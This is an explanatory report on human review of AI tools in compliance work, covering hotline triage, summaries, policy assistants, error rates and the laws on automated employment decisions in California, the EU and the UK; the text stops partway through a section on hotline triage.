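# Human review of AI in investigations, hotline analytics and policy management

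## What does AI do in compliance work, and what counts as human review?

Compliance means making sure that an organisation and its people follow the law and the organisation's own rules. Most larger companies and public bodies have a dedicated team for it. The team runs a hotline, a channel for employees and outsiders to report possible misconduct by phone, web form, chat or in person, either anonymously or by name. It also investigates those reports, writes internal policies on matters such as gifts or harassment, and monitors payments and messages for signs of wrongdoing. This takes a lot of reading, sorting and writing, and AI systems now do part of it.

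Companies that sell these systems advise customers to keep a person in charge of the results. The advice doesn't specify which steps the person should review, whether the review should happen before or after a result takes effect, or what the person should compare the result with. The answers depend on what the AI does at each step.

### One report, from intake to closure

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse clerk in Poland uses her employer's web form to report, anonymously and in Polish, that the site manager approves invoices for deliveries that never arrive. In her last sentence, she adds that a colleague who asked about the invoices lost his shifts the week after.

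NAVEX's *Where AI fits in whistleblowing and incident management* describes most of the AI functions that her report could now pass through. The description comes from a company that sells hotline, case-management and policy software, and it includes no error rates.

At intake, the software generates follow-up questions based on what she has written, such as which supplier and which months were involved. It translates her text for an investigator at head office and keeps the original. A classifier then suggests an issue type, here probably fraud, and a risk category. That suggestion informs triage, the decision about what a report concerns, how urgent it is, who handles it and whether anyone investigates. Name matching compares the people she mentions with the staff list, allowing for different spellings, accents and character sets, so that the team can keep an implicated manager out of the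 case file. The software also searches for related cases and might find a two-year-old complaint about the same site.

Once the investigation is open, AI summarises the case file and its attachments, which could be sixty pages of delivery notes. In larger cases, document search ranks emails by likely relevance. AI also tidies the investigator's notes and translates messages to and from the clerk. After the case closes, it becomes one row in a data set that the head of compliance can query in plain language, for instance to find out how many fraud allegations from Polish sites were substantiated, meaning that investigators found evidence to support them.

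A case can also begin without a reporter, when monitoring software flags an odd pattern of payments. AI may also affect a report's content before the organisation receives it. NAVEX's *What AI exposure means for Compliance roles* cites a 2026 benchmark report by Safecall, a hotline provider, which notes growing signs that employees draft their reports with public AI tools. These tools can change the wording and drop useful detail.

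These functions determine much of what the investigator sees first, though none of them decides whether the manager is guilty. If the classifier files the report under fraud and the summary covers only the invoices, the colleague's lost shifts, a possible case of retaliation, can be dropped before anyone has considered them. NAVEX's *2026 State of Risk & Compliance Report* (2026) warns that in AI triage, a wrong category can shape the whole investigation, follow-up questions can compound the mistake, and the secondary parts of a report can get lost. Agents, which carry a case through several steps on their own, would give people fewer chances to notice such errors.

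### One policy, from draft to publication

Suppose the same company lowers its gift limit from €100 to €50. A language model drafts the new text from the old policy and a short instruction, and the policy's owner edits it. The software summarises the changes for the approvers so they don't have to compare the versions line by line. After publication, an employee asks the policy assistant whether they may accept a €70 dinner from a supplier. The assistant searches the approved documents and returns an answer with a citation.

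Policy work has natural points for human review before publication, because somebody has to approve the text anyway. There is no such point when an AI assistant answers employees' questions about the policy. An employee can ask about a dinner invitation, read the answer and go, and compliance staff may never learn of the exchange.

### How the systems work and where they go wrong

A classifier assigns items to categories. Developers train it on past items that people have labelled. For each new item, it computes a score per category, and the category with the highest score, or any category scoring above a set threshold, becomes the label. Some products instead give a large language model the report and a list of categories to choose from. Many alerts and name matches also use a score and a cut-off. Classifiers tend to fail on kinds of misconduct that were rare in the training data, on unusual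 wording, and on reports that contain two allegations when the system has room for only one. They also reproduce the habits of the people who labelled the old cases. If case handlers used to file harassment complaints under "workplace civility", a classifier trained on their labels will do the same. NAVEX's global report lists the removal of human bias among the benefits of AI in investigations, which is hard to accept as a general claim when classifiers learn from human labels.

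Summarisers are usually language models, which generate a summary piece by piece, each piece being a likely continuation given the source and the summary so far. The summary can add things that are not in the source, turn "she alleges that he approved" into "he approved", or leave out an important sentence. Omissions are harder to catch because a smooth summary gives no sign that anything is missing. Machine translation has much the same weakness, and checking it is harder because the reviewer often cannot read the original.

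The policy assistant works in two stages. Software first divides the approved documents into passages and, when an employee asks a question, retrieves those closest to it in meaning. A language model then writes an answer from them. Either stage can fail. If someone left last year's policy in the index, the system may retrieve the €100 limit and tell the employee that the dinner is fine, accurately citing a document that no longer applies. It may also retrieve the right clause on gifts but miss a stricter one on public officials. NAVEX itself says the available guidance is not enough when local law overrides the policy, two policies conflict, or the facts fall outside both.

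### How many organisations use them

The fullest recent figures also come from NAVEX, which surveyed 1,179 executives worldwide between 5 January and 5 February 2026. Training was the most common use of AI in compliance, at 42%, and hotlines were among the less common, at 18%. The 363 American respondents, covered separately in NAVEX's *State of Risk & Compliance in the US* (2026), reported less use in almost every area.

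Two NAVEX articles about this survey give different percentages for the same uses. *What AI exposure means for Compliance roles* gives the worldwide figures. *What do we know about AI adoption in risk and compliance?* ranks risk assessment first, at 49%, and attributes its numbers to "respondents" without naming a country.

| Use of AI in compliance | Worldwide (1,179) | United States (363) | Article with unnamed sample |
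|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 42% | 31% | 45% |
| Risk assessment | 35% | 21% | 49% |
| Monitoring for wrongdoing | 33% | 21% | 28% |
| Reporting and analytics | 32% | 25% | 41% |
| Investigations | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| Policy administration | 29% | about 30% | 27% |
| Hotlines | 18% | 12% | not given |

The last column does not match the British or French results either, and probably describes Japan. NAVEX's *The State of Risk & Compliance in Japan 2026* (2026) is based on responses from 102 executives, and the company announced it under the headline *Planned AI Use for Misconduct Monitoring and Internal Investigations Nearly Doubles*. In the puzzling article, AI use for monitoring rises from 28% now to 50% within twelve months, and use for investigations rises from 27% to 46%, which fits that headline. Worldwide, use for monitoring stays at 33% and use for investigations rises from 29%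 to 36%. The match with Japan is an inference, and the column could instead describe the survey's 103 German respondents. The worldwide column is the better choice for general purposes.

NAVEX also appears to overstate one of its headline findings, that only 4% of respondents use no AI anywhere in their compliance programme. In the chart in its American edition, the 4% are respondents who use no AI anywhere in the organisation, and another 18% use it in other functions but not in compliance. If nobody chose both answers, about 22% of all compliance programmes in the survey, and about 32% of the American ones, use no AI.

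That would bring NAVEX close to Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), in which more than 83% of 193 leaders reported using AI. Only about 25% of them said their organisation had a strong governance framework for it. Other surveys differ on particular uses, as expected given their different samples and questions. The figure for using AI in risk assessment is 50% among chief compliance officers in KPMG (2026), while the figure for risk assessment and monitoring combined is nearly 40% in Compliance Week's *CW survey*. In the law firm White & Case's 2025 survey, *Artificial intelligence in the compliance function*, respondents used AI mainly to summarise and review documents, and most users were at an early stage.

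An AI error in a hotline can cause a complaint to be overlooked. Worldwide, 22% of NAVEX's respondents expect to use AI in their hotlines within a year. NAVEX's *State of Risk & Compliance in the UK* (2026) puts the figure for Britain at 32%. Use is higher among organisations that have had repeated compliance problems. Among American organisations, 21% of those with two or more problems in the past two years use AI in the hotline, compared with 7% of those with none. NAVEX's *State of Risk & Compliance in France* (2026) reports 31% and 10%, though each group has only about forty organisations. Perhaps the problems led these organisations to buy the tools, but the survey can't establish which caused which. The percentages also don't show how many cases the AI is used on, how often it is wrong, or whether anyone checks its work.

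### Missed cases and false alarms

The value of a check depends on which errors it can find. NAVEX's hotline benchmark gives a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, so a company of 60,000 people at that rate would receive about 1,000 a year. Suppose 50 of these are serious, and a classifier marks 135 reports as urgent, of which 40 are serious and 95 are not.

The 10 serious reports that the system left unmarked are missed cases, or false negatives. The 95 harmless reports that it marked are false alarms, or false positives. Sensitivity is the share of serious reports that the system marks, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Lawyers who review documents call this recall. Specificity is the share of harmless reports that the system leaves unmarked, here 855 of 950, or 90%.

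Overall accuracy is a poor guide when only 50 of 1,000 reports are serious. The classifier classifies 895 of them correctly. A system that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly but miss every serious case. Lowering the threshold for "urgent" catches more of the serious cases but also produces more false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

### Before effect, by sample, or on appeal

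NAVEX is not quite consistent about when AI needs human review. In its article on compliance roles, it says a person should review every AI contribution to investigations, risk assessments, policy answers and decisions about third parties. In its global report, it calls for human judgment at "the most consequential decision points", which is a much smaller set. The inconsistency is partly because "human review" can mean at least three different arrangements.

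In review before effect, a person examines the AI's output and can reject it before anyone acts on it. The effect can be inaction, as when a classifier puts a report at the bottom of the queue and nobody follows it up. A team that reads only the 135 flagged reports will clear up the 95 false alarms but never see the 10 missed cases, where the classifier's decision took effect without review. To review triage before effect, somebody has to look at the unflagged reports as well.

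In sample review, a person examines a random or risk-based selection of outputs, usually after they have been used. If the company draws 100 of its 865 unflagged reports at random, it should expect to find about one of the ten missed cases, with a roughly 30% chance of finding none. Repeated over months, such samples give a fair idea of how often the system misses something, but they do little for the clerk whose report was not sampled.

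The weakest arrangement is review only on appeal, where a person looks at a decision only if somebody objects. It works only if the affected person knows about the decision and is willing to come back. That is a poor assumption for hotlines, where a median of 55% of reports are anonymous and only 31% of anonymous reporters follow up on what they sent, according to NAVEX's benchmark data. Review on appeal suits a policy assistant even less, because an employee who gets a wrong answer has no reason to appeal.

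What the reviewer checks matters as well as when the review happens. An investigator who reads the AI's summary and accepts the label "fraud" has approved the output. Corroborating it means checking it against the underlying evidence, for example by opening the original report and finding the sentence about the lost shifts. The case system records both kinds of review with the same tick. The difference matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking or to miss what the system did not flag.

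### How much review a step needs

No organisation can corroborate every output before use, and for some outputs doing so would be a waste. Where the law requires a person to decide, that requirement sets the minimum level of review. Elsewhere, the level of review depends mostly on four criteria.

The first consideration is severity, or how badly an error can hurt someone. A clumsy sentence in a case note does little harm, but a false name match can draw an innocent employee into an investigation, and a missed threat can leave a reporter exposed.

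Mistakes also differ in how reversible they are. The team can correct a wrong category the next morning if the case has not moved, but it cannot take back a message that revealed the clerk's identity to her manager. Evidence that someone deleted while the report sat in a low-priority queue may be permanently lost.

Detectability is how likely someone is to notice the error in the ordinary course of work. False alarms tend to come to light because a person picks up the case and finds little in it. Missed cases go unnoticed, yet the instinct is to assign reviewers to the cases the system flagged. An error that is severe, permanent and hard to notice calls for review before the AI's output takes effect. Sampling may be enough for an error that is mild, easy to undo and likely to surface anyway.

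The last criterion is whether a reviewer can check the output against a source. Unlike the others, it determines whether review can achieve anything. A summary easily meets it if the reviewer can open the original in one click and the original is short enough to read. A translation meets it only if the reviewer knows the original language or can ask someone who does. A risk score given without reasons barely meets it.

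Checking AI output takes effort even when the reviewer has the source. NAVEX describes a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants, some of whom used the language model GPT-4. On many tasks, GPT-4 made them faster and improved their work. In one task, the financial data suggested one conclusion, but employee interviews gave reason to read the figures differently. GPT-4 often followed the figures, and consultants who used it reached the right answer less often than those who worked without it, even though they had the interviews too. The task was business strategy, but an investigator who weighs payment records against witness statements faces much the same problem. A sign-off adds little protection when the reviewer has no usable source or no time to read it, so the organisation has to provide the source and the time or keep AI output out of that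 step.

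## When does the law require a person to decide?

In California, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the relevant laws mostly apply once an AI output contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone, which in compliance work usually means disciplining or dismissing an employee. They do not require organisations to review everything their AI produces. For example, a clumsy translation of a hotline report rarely falls under these laws until somebody acts on it.

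Laws differ widely in how much they require a person to do. Employers in California will soon have to corroborate an automated output before dismissing someone mainly because of it. Under EU data protection law, the test is whether a person really took part in the decision. The EU's AI Act regulates the tool regardless of who makes the decision. UK law now often allows a person to become involved only after the decision, if the employee asks. US prosecutors also publish guidance on company compliance programmes, but it gives employees no rights.

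### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. The act adds a part to California's Labor Code that becomes operative on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) contains the chaptered text, the version filed as law.

An early law-firm note, National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, wrongly gives the law's start date as 1 January 2027. Section 1526.7 of the new part clearly sets it in July. The short summary that GovBuddy prints above the statute is also unreliable. It states that an employer may use such a system for discipline if the worker consents, but the statute contains no such rule.

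The law covers any "automated decision system", which it defines as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that issues a simplified output such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. The output must assist or replace a person's discretionary judgment, and the system must have a material impact on people. The law does not cover spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators or databases.

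Because a tool only has to assist a decision to qualify, a fraud score that a manager merely consults can count. It is less clear whether an AI-written case summary qualifies. A four-page summary is hardly a simplified output, but one that ends with "allegation substantiated" contains a classification. The law applies to cities, school districts and state agencies as well as companies. A collective agreement that meets certain conditions can waive it, and a narrow exemption covers some federally regulated aircraft and defence work.

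Under Section 1522, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other relevant information. The statute's examples of other information include managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision but can still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

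This goes further than a sign-off, but the choice of data leaves a gap. In an example from the law-firm note with the wrong date, an AI system reads timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. A reviewer who opens the personnel file finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the output. A reviewer who checked only the timecards would have confirmed every absence the system counted. The statute allows that narrower check, which catches a system's misreading of its data but often misses data that were wrong or incomplete to begin with.

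The statute also leaves "primarily" undefined. Most internal investigations that start with an alert go on to gather other evidence, such as receipts, emails and an interview, and the decision rests on that evidence. An employer could reasonably argue that it did not rely primarily on the system, though no court has yet ruled on the point. The argument is weak when the file contains little besides the score.

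If the employer relied primarily on the system, it must give the employee a separate written notice, in plain language, when it announces the decision. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on the system, that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, that retaliation is illegal, and whom to contact. The corroboration therefore has to happen before the decision takes effect, or the notice would be false. If the employee asks, the employer must also give her a description of her data that the system used, with other people's personal information anonymised. That protection matters if some of the data came from a colleague's report.

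### Who has to prove what

Section 1526.1(c) puts much of the burden of proof on the employer. In proceedings over the review rules, the party bringing the case must first show that the employer used an automated decision system to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. An employer that corroborated the output but kept no record of doing so could lose.

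"Deactivation" usually means shutting a gig worker out of an app, and here it looks like a leftover from an earlier version of the bill. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive official digests, which show that the legislature removed "deactivation" from the list of covered decisions and changed "worker" to "employee". Even section 1526.1(c) ends by referring to a "disciplinary or termination decision". Another law-firm note, National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, describes the trigger as covering disciplinary and termination decisions. The legislature probably meant that, but the text it enacted still includes "deactivation".

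The slip should not matter when an employer fires someone for misconduct, since that is a disciplinary decision. It could matter to an employee who loses her job because a model ranked her the least productive on her team. Her employer could argue that the decision was neither disciplinary nor a deactivation, and that she has to prove her case in the ordinary way.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and in a civil action they can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. Employees cannot sue under it directly. According to the note that gives the correct date, some will probably try to do so through California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees claim Labor Code penalties for themselves and their colleagues. A $500 penalty for one dismissal is trivial to a large employer, but the potential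 liability grows if the same faulty process produced hundreds of warnings and dismissals.

### What the vetoed bill would have done

The legislature had passed a broader bill, SB 7, in September 2025, with similar rules on discipline. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reported at the time that the bill would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system and require a person to review any decision the system primarily made. SB 7 would also have required employers to notify workers at least 30 days before starting to use such a system. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, it would have covered independent contractors as well as employees, and almost every employment decision, from hiring to job assignments.

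Business groups objected to including contractors and to the cost. In *Veto Request*, state senator Choi (2025) complained that the bill regulated low-risk systems, even where a person also took part in the decision, and that unions could waive it in their contracts. Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. In his message, quoted at length in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he criticised "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought it wrong to ban customer ratings as the main input to a system, but neither complaint was about having a person check a dismissal.

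SB 947 began as a narrower bill, and the legislature narrowed it further. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in June 2026 required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation. The enacted law requires only corroboration, which can use the system's own data. It also no longer covers contractors, and it replaces the right to a copy of twelve months of data with a right to a description.

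Another deletion matters most to compliance teams. The June version banned systems that predict a worker's behaviour, beliefs or intentions if the employer meant to use the prediction in an employment decision. That ban would have covered software that scores staff on how likely they are to leak data or commit fraud. The enacted law bars employers from using a system to predict which workers exercise their legal rights and take adverse action against them for it, or to infer protected characteristics such as religion or disability. Reporting misconduct is often a legal right, so an employer that used a model to find likely whistleblowers and punish them would still break the law. Ordinary fraud scoring remains legal, subject to the rules on discipline.

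Employers kept opposing the bill in 2026. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that it would raise costs, expose small firms to litigation and discourage tools that can reduce bias. The narrower final text addresses some of these objections, and the legislature had removed individual workers' right to sue. Two weeks before the bill reached the governor, the Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents large software companies, welcomed those changes but complained that it was unclear when reliance becomes "primary" or when an impact is "material". It also warned that one dismissal could fall under several California frameworks, each with its own definitions and triggers.

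The complaint about "primary" is correct, and litigation will probably be needed to settle the matter. The complaint about overlap is weaker for human review, because a reviewer who properly checks an output against the evidence will usually satisfy more than one framework. Most of the extra work is in notices and records.

Supporters of the bill cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers. Of those, 20% let it make final decisions without human input. A survey by a CV website is weak evidence of how often this happens, and it covered pay rises and layoffs as well as other dismissals. But if the true figure were even a small fraction of that, the ban on sole reliance would apply to something some managers already do.

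### California's privacy regulations

California also has separate rules on automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply when a business uses automated technology to make a "significant decision" about a California resident, including an employee. The law firm Littler lists hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination among the covered decisions. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027, six months before SB 947 begins.

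These regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The agency defines substantial replacement as using the output to decide "without human involvement". For the involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must meet all three conditions, so a manager who has the authority but looks only at the score doesn't qualify.

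If no such person takes part, the business must tell people about the technology before using it, and they have a right to learn how it was applied to them. The business must generally let them opt out, though it can offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead. It must also carry out a risk assessment that records the system's logic, its known limitations and how the business will use the output.

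So a company can avoid most of these duties by having a competent person make the decision. Earlier drafts would not have allowed that. According to the Business Software Alliance, they also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision. The agency dropped this wording, even though critics warned that employers could rely heavily on a system and keep a person for show. The three-part test is presumably meant to address that concern, since a person kept for show would fail it.

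Under SB 947, by contrast, an employer that relied primarily on the system must notify the employee even if it had a competent reviewer. The two sets of rules also cover different organisations. Government bodies and many non-profits are not "businesses" under the privacy rules, but a city that dismisses a clerk based on a fraud score is an employer under SB 947. A company can be subject to both, because SB 947 expressly leaves the privacy regulations in place.

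### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dismissing an employee has a legal effect because it ends a contract. The Court of Justice of the EU treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so an employer can break it even if the employee never objects.

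The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer would struggle to use them for a dismissal. It can hardly call an unreviewed dismissal necessary when a manager could have read the file, and someone who depends on the employer for a salary can rarely consent freely. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

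On 7 December 2023, the Court limited how far the word "solely" can be used to avoid the rule. Almost any process involves a person somewhere, so the word seems to make the rule easy to avoid. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave her only general information, citing trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision.

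The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank usually would not have one.

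A company that buys fraud scores from an outside vendor is in much the same position as the bank. If its managers nearly always dismiss people with a high score, the vendor's scoring may itself come under Article 22. How the ruling applies is less certain when the employer runs the software itself, because no second company is withholding the explanation. The employer would still have to show that its managers did more than follow the software's result.

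The rate at which managers depart from the score is useful but not conclusive evidence here. A reviewer might agree with 98% of a tool's alerts because the tool is good or because the reviewer doesn't check them. The files should make it possible to tell which.

### What makes a person's involvement meaningful

Europe's data protection authorities set out the accepted test for human involvement in guidelines revised in 2018. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automated results without any real influence on them does not count as human involvement. California's privacy agency later arrived at almost the same test.

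The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard in an April 2023 case against Uber, which had shut several drivers out of its app because it suspected them of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but it could not show that the review had any substance. The court found that the staff's involvement was not much more than symbolic and ruled against the company.

These tests concern what the reviewer knows, reads and can change. None sets a minimum review time, but the time spent is good evidence of whether the reviewer met them. A manager who approves forty dismissals in an hour is unlikely to have considered all the relevant data in each. The same doubt arises if the software shows her a score but hides the transactions behind it.

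The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital rules. The new wording would list the situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would weaken the best argument against automated dismissal, although employees would keep the right to human intervention. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree before the changes became law.

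### The United Kingdom's move towards review on request

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

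The bigger change is that organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and arrange human intervention on request. In practice, this allows human review to wait until an appeal, whereas the EU generally requires a person to take part before the decision takes effect. Appeal suits a dismissed employee better than an anonymous reporter, but by the time she appeals, the employee has already lost her salary and perhaps her reputation.

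Two limits on automated decisions matter in misconduct cases. Strict conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or trade union membership, and expense claims can easily contain both. The 2025 Act also created a simplified legal basis for processing personal data for certain purposes, including detecting crime. An employer that relies on this basis may not take a significant decision by automated means alone, so it would have to involve a person or choose another legal basis.

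British employment law makes a fully automated dismissal unwise. Under the disciplinary code of practice from Acas, the state's workplace conciliation service, employers should investigate, hold a meeting and offer an appeal. An employment tribunal can raise an award by up to 25% if an employer unreasonably ignores the code.

### High-risk tools under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and on deployers, the organisations that use it. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and its fourth point covers employment. It includes systems intended for decisions about working conditions, promotion or dismissal. It also includes systems that allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour"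 of workers. EU legislators postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Article 6(3) lets a system listed in Annex III escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It has to meet at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
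- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It carries out a preparatory task for an assessment.

These exceptions do not apply to systems that profile people, which the Act always treats as high-risk if they fall within Annex III. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market.

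Many AI functions in a compliance department should stay out of the high-risk class. The preamble to the Act lists translating documents, handling files and sorting incoming documents into categories as examples of limited tasks. Translating a hotline report fits that description well, and so does labelling it "fraud" or "harassment". A policy assistant that explains the gift limit does not evaluate people, and neither does software that checks for duplicate supplier invoices.

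The position changes when the output is about a person. If a tool ranks employees by their risk of committing fraud, it monitors and evaluates their behaviour and also profiles them. The same is probably true of a triage system that raises a report's urgency because of the accused manager's record. If an investigation assistant recommends whether to find an allegation substantiated, and the company uses its findings to decide on dismissals, the provider will struggle to claim that the tool has no material influence on those decisions.

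Summaries are the hardest case. Summarising a witness statement is often preparatory work, but the summary can decide the outcome if nobody reads the statement itself. Whether it counts as preparatory depends partly on how the provider describes the product and how easily the reader can get to the original.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on these distinctions, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft in May. The guidelines will influence regulators, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. A vendor that claims an exception should therefore be able to justify it from the Act's wording.

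Buyers can also create a high-risk system by accident. Suppose an investigator pastes a case file into a general-purpose chatbot and the company starts using the answers to decide whom to dismiss. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on a provider's duties. These are much heavier than a deployer's and include technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

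### Why a human decision-maker does not change the classification

Vendors often describe their products as "decision support" and point out that the customer always makes the final decision. That can keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't take the tool out of the high-risk class.

Whether the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk depends mainly on what the provider intends it to do. A system for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour falls within Annex III even if it never recommends a decision. The exceptions in Article 6(3) depend on how much the system influences decisions and what kind of task it performs. Having a person sign every dismissal letter is therefore not enough to qualify for an exception, because a score may still strongly influence each dismissal. The exceptions do not apply to a system that profiles employees, however little it influences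 decisions.

The structure of the Act also suggests that human oversight does not remove a system from the high-risk class. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. If human oversight were enough to remove a system from that class, a provider could avoid the Act's other requirements by complying with Article 14.

Under that article, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

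Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It must also tell individuals when such a system helps make decisions about them.

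Neither article requires a person to approve every output. The AI Act requires a second person to confirm the result only for certain systems that identify people by their biometric data. For other high-risk systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. An employer could therefore comply with the Act while overseeing a high-risk tool partly by checking a sample of its outputs. However, Article 22 of the GDPR usually gives the employer a separate reason to check each dismissal individually.

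Under a transitional rule, a system already on the market before the duties begin generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. Well after December 2027, some companies will still be using older versions of these tools that the duties don't cover.

### One dismissal for expense fraud

Suppose in 2028 a company with staff in California, Germany and Britain uses an AI tool to check expenses. The tool compares claims with card payments, calendars and travel bookings, and gives every employee a fraud score out of 100. A sales representative scores 91 because she has submitted eleven restaurant bills twice, and the company dismisses her. The legal result depends on where she works and what happened between the score and the dismissal.

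| Between the score and the dismissal | California (SB 947) | EU (GDPR, Article 22) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software sends a dismissal letter to anyone who scores above 90 | Unlawful, because the employer relied solely on the system | Unlawful unless an exception applies, which is unlikely | High-risk, and the employer probably breaches its oversight duties |
| An HR manager sees the score and approves the dismissal within a minute | Unlawful, because nobody corroborated the output | Probably still a solely automated decision | High-risk, and the manager may lack the required competence or support |
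| An investigator examines the bills and payments, interviews her and confirms the fraud | Lawful, with a notice if the employer relied primarily on the score | Outside Article 22 | High-risk, with the same duties as before |

The tool is high-risk in every row because it evaluates employees' behaviour and gives each employee a score. Annex III exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, but only in its point on credit scoring, not in its point on employment. It would be much easier to argue that a tool performs a narrow procedural task if it only marked duplicate bills, without rating the people who submitted them.

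Now suppose there was no fraud. The expense app failed during several uploads, she submitted the bills again, and the finance department rejected the duplicates, so she was never overpaid. A reviewer who compares the score with the claims will find eleven duplicates, as the tool reported. To discover the mistake, the reviewer has to check what the company paid out or ask her.

In California, a reviewer who does this should conclude that the output was misleading, and the company then may not use it to dismiss her. If the reviewer looks only at the claims, the company can argue that it used the data behind the output, which the statute permits. The Labor Commissioner might answer that the duplicates support the score but not the decision to fire her, and section 1522 requires the employer to corroborate the decision. The better reading probably favours her, but it relies on an untested distinction.

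In Germany, the reviewer's failure to look at the payments would count against the company under the GDPR, because a meaningful review covers all the relevant data. The employee could also ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act grants that right when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal effects and the person considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a manager made the decision. Under German employment law, the employer must also consult the works council, if there is one, before any dismissal, and must normally hear the employee before dismissing her on suspicion alone.

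If she works in Britain and the software dismissed her by itself, she could demand that a person review the case, and the reviewer might discover the failed uploads. But if the company had processed her expenses on the simplified legal basis for detecting crime, it would have broken the rules from the start.

The possible penalties vary widely. California's civil penalty is $500 per violation. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties under the AI Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR is €20 million or 4%. Regulators are unlikely to impose fines near the EU maximums over a single dismissal, and they would look at how the company handled everyone else who scored above 90.

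## Which hotline reports must a person read, and when?

It is safest for a trained person to read every report within a few days, with AI helping to decide which ones to read first. Most organisations receive few enough reports to do this. The laws on automated decisions mostly apply near the end of a case, when an employer is about to discipline someone, but a mistake in triage can mean that no case ever starts.

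### How triage can bury a report

A triage system usually gives each report a category, a severity rating and a route. The category is the subject, such as fraud or harassment. The severity rating reflects how harmful or urgent the matter seems. The route is the team that receives the report, and fixed rules often determine it from the category and severity. A company might send reports of serious fraud to its central investigators within a day, and minor workplace complaints to the local site, which has thirty days to respond.

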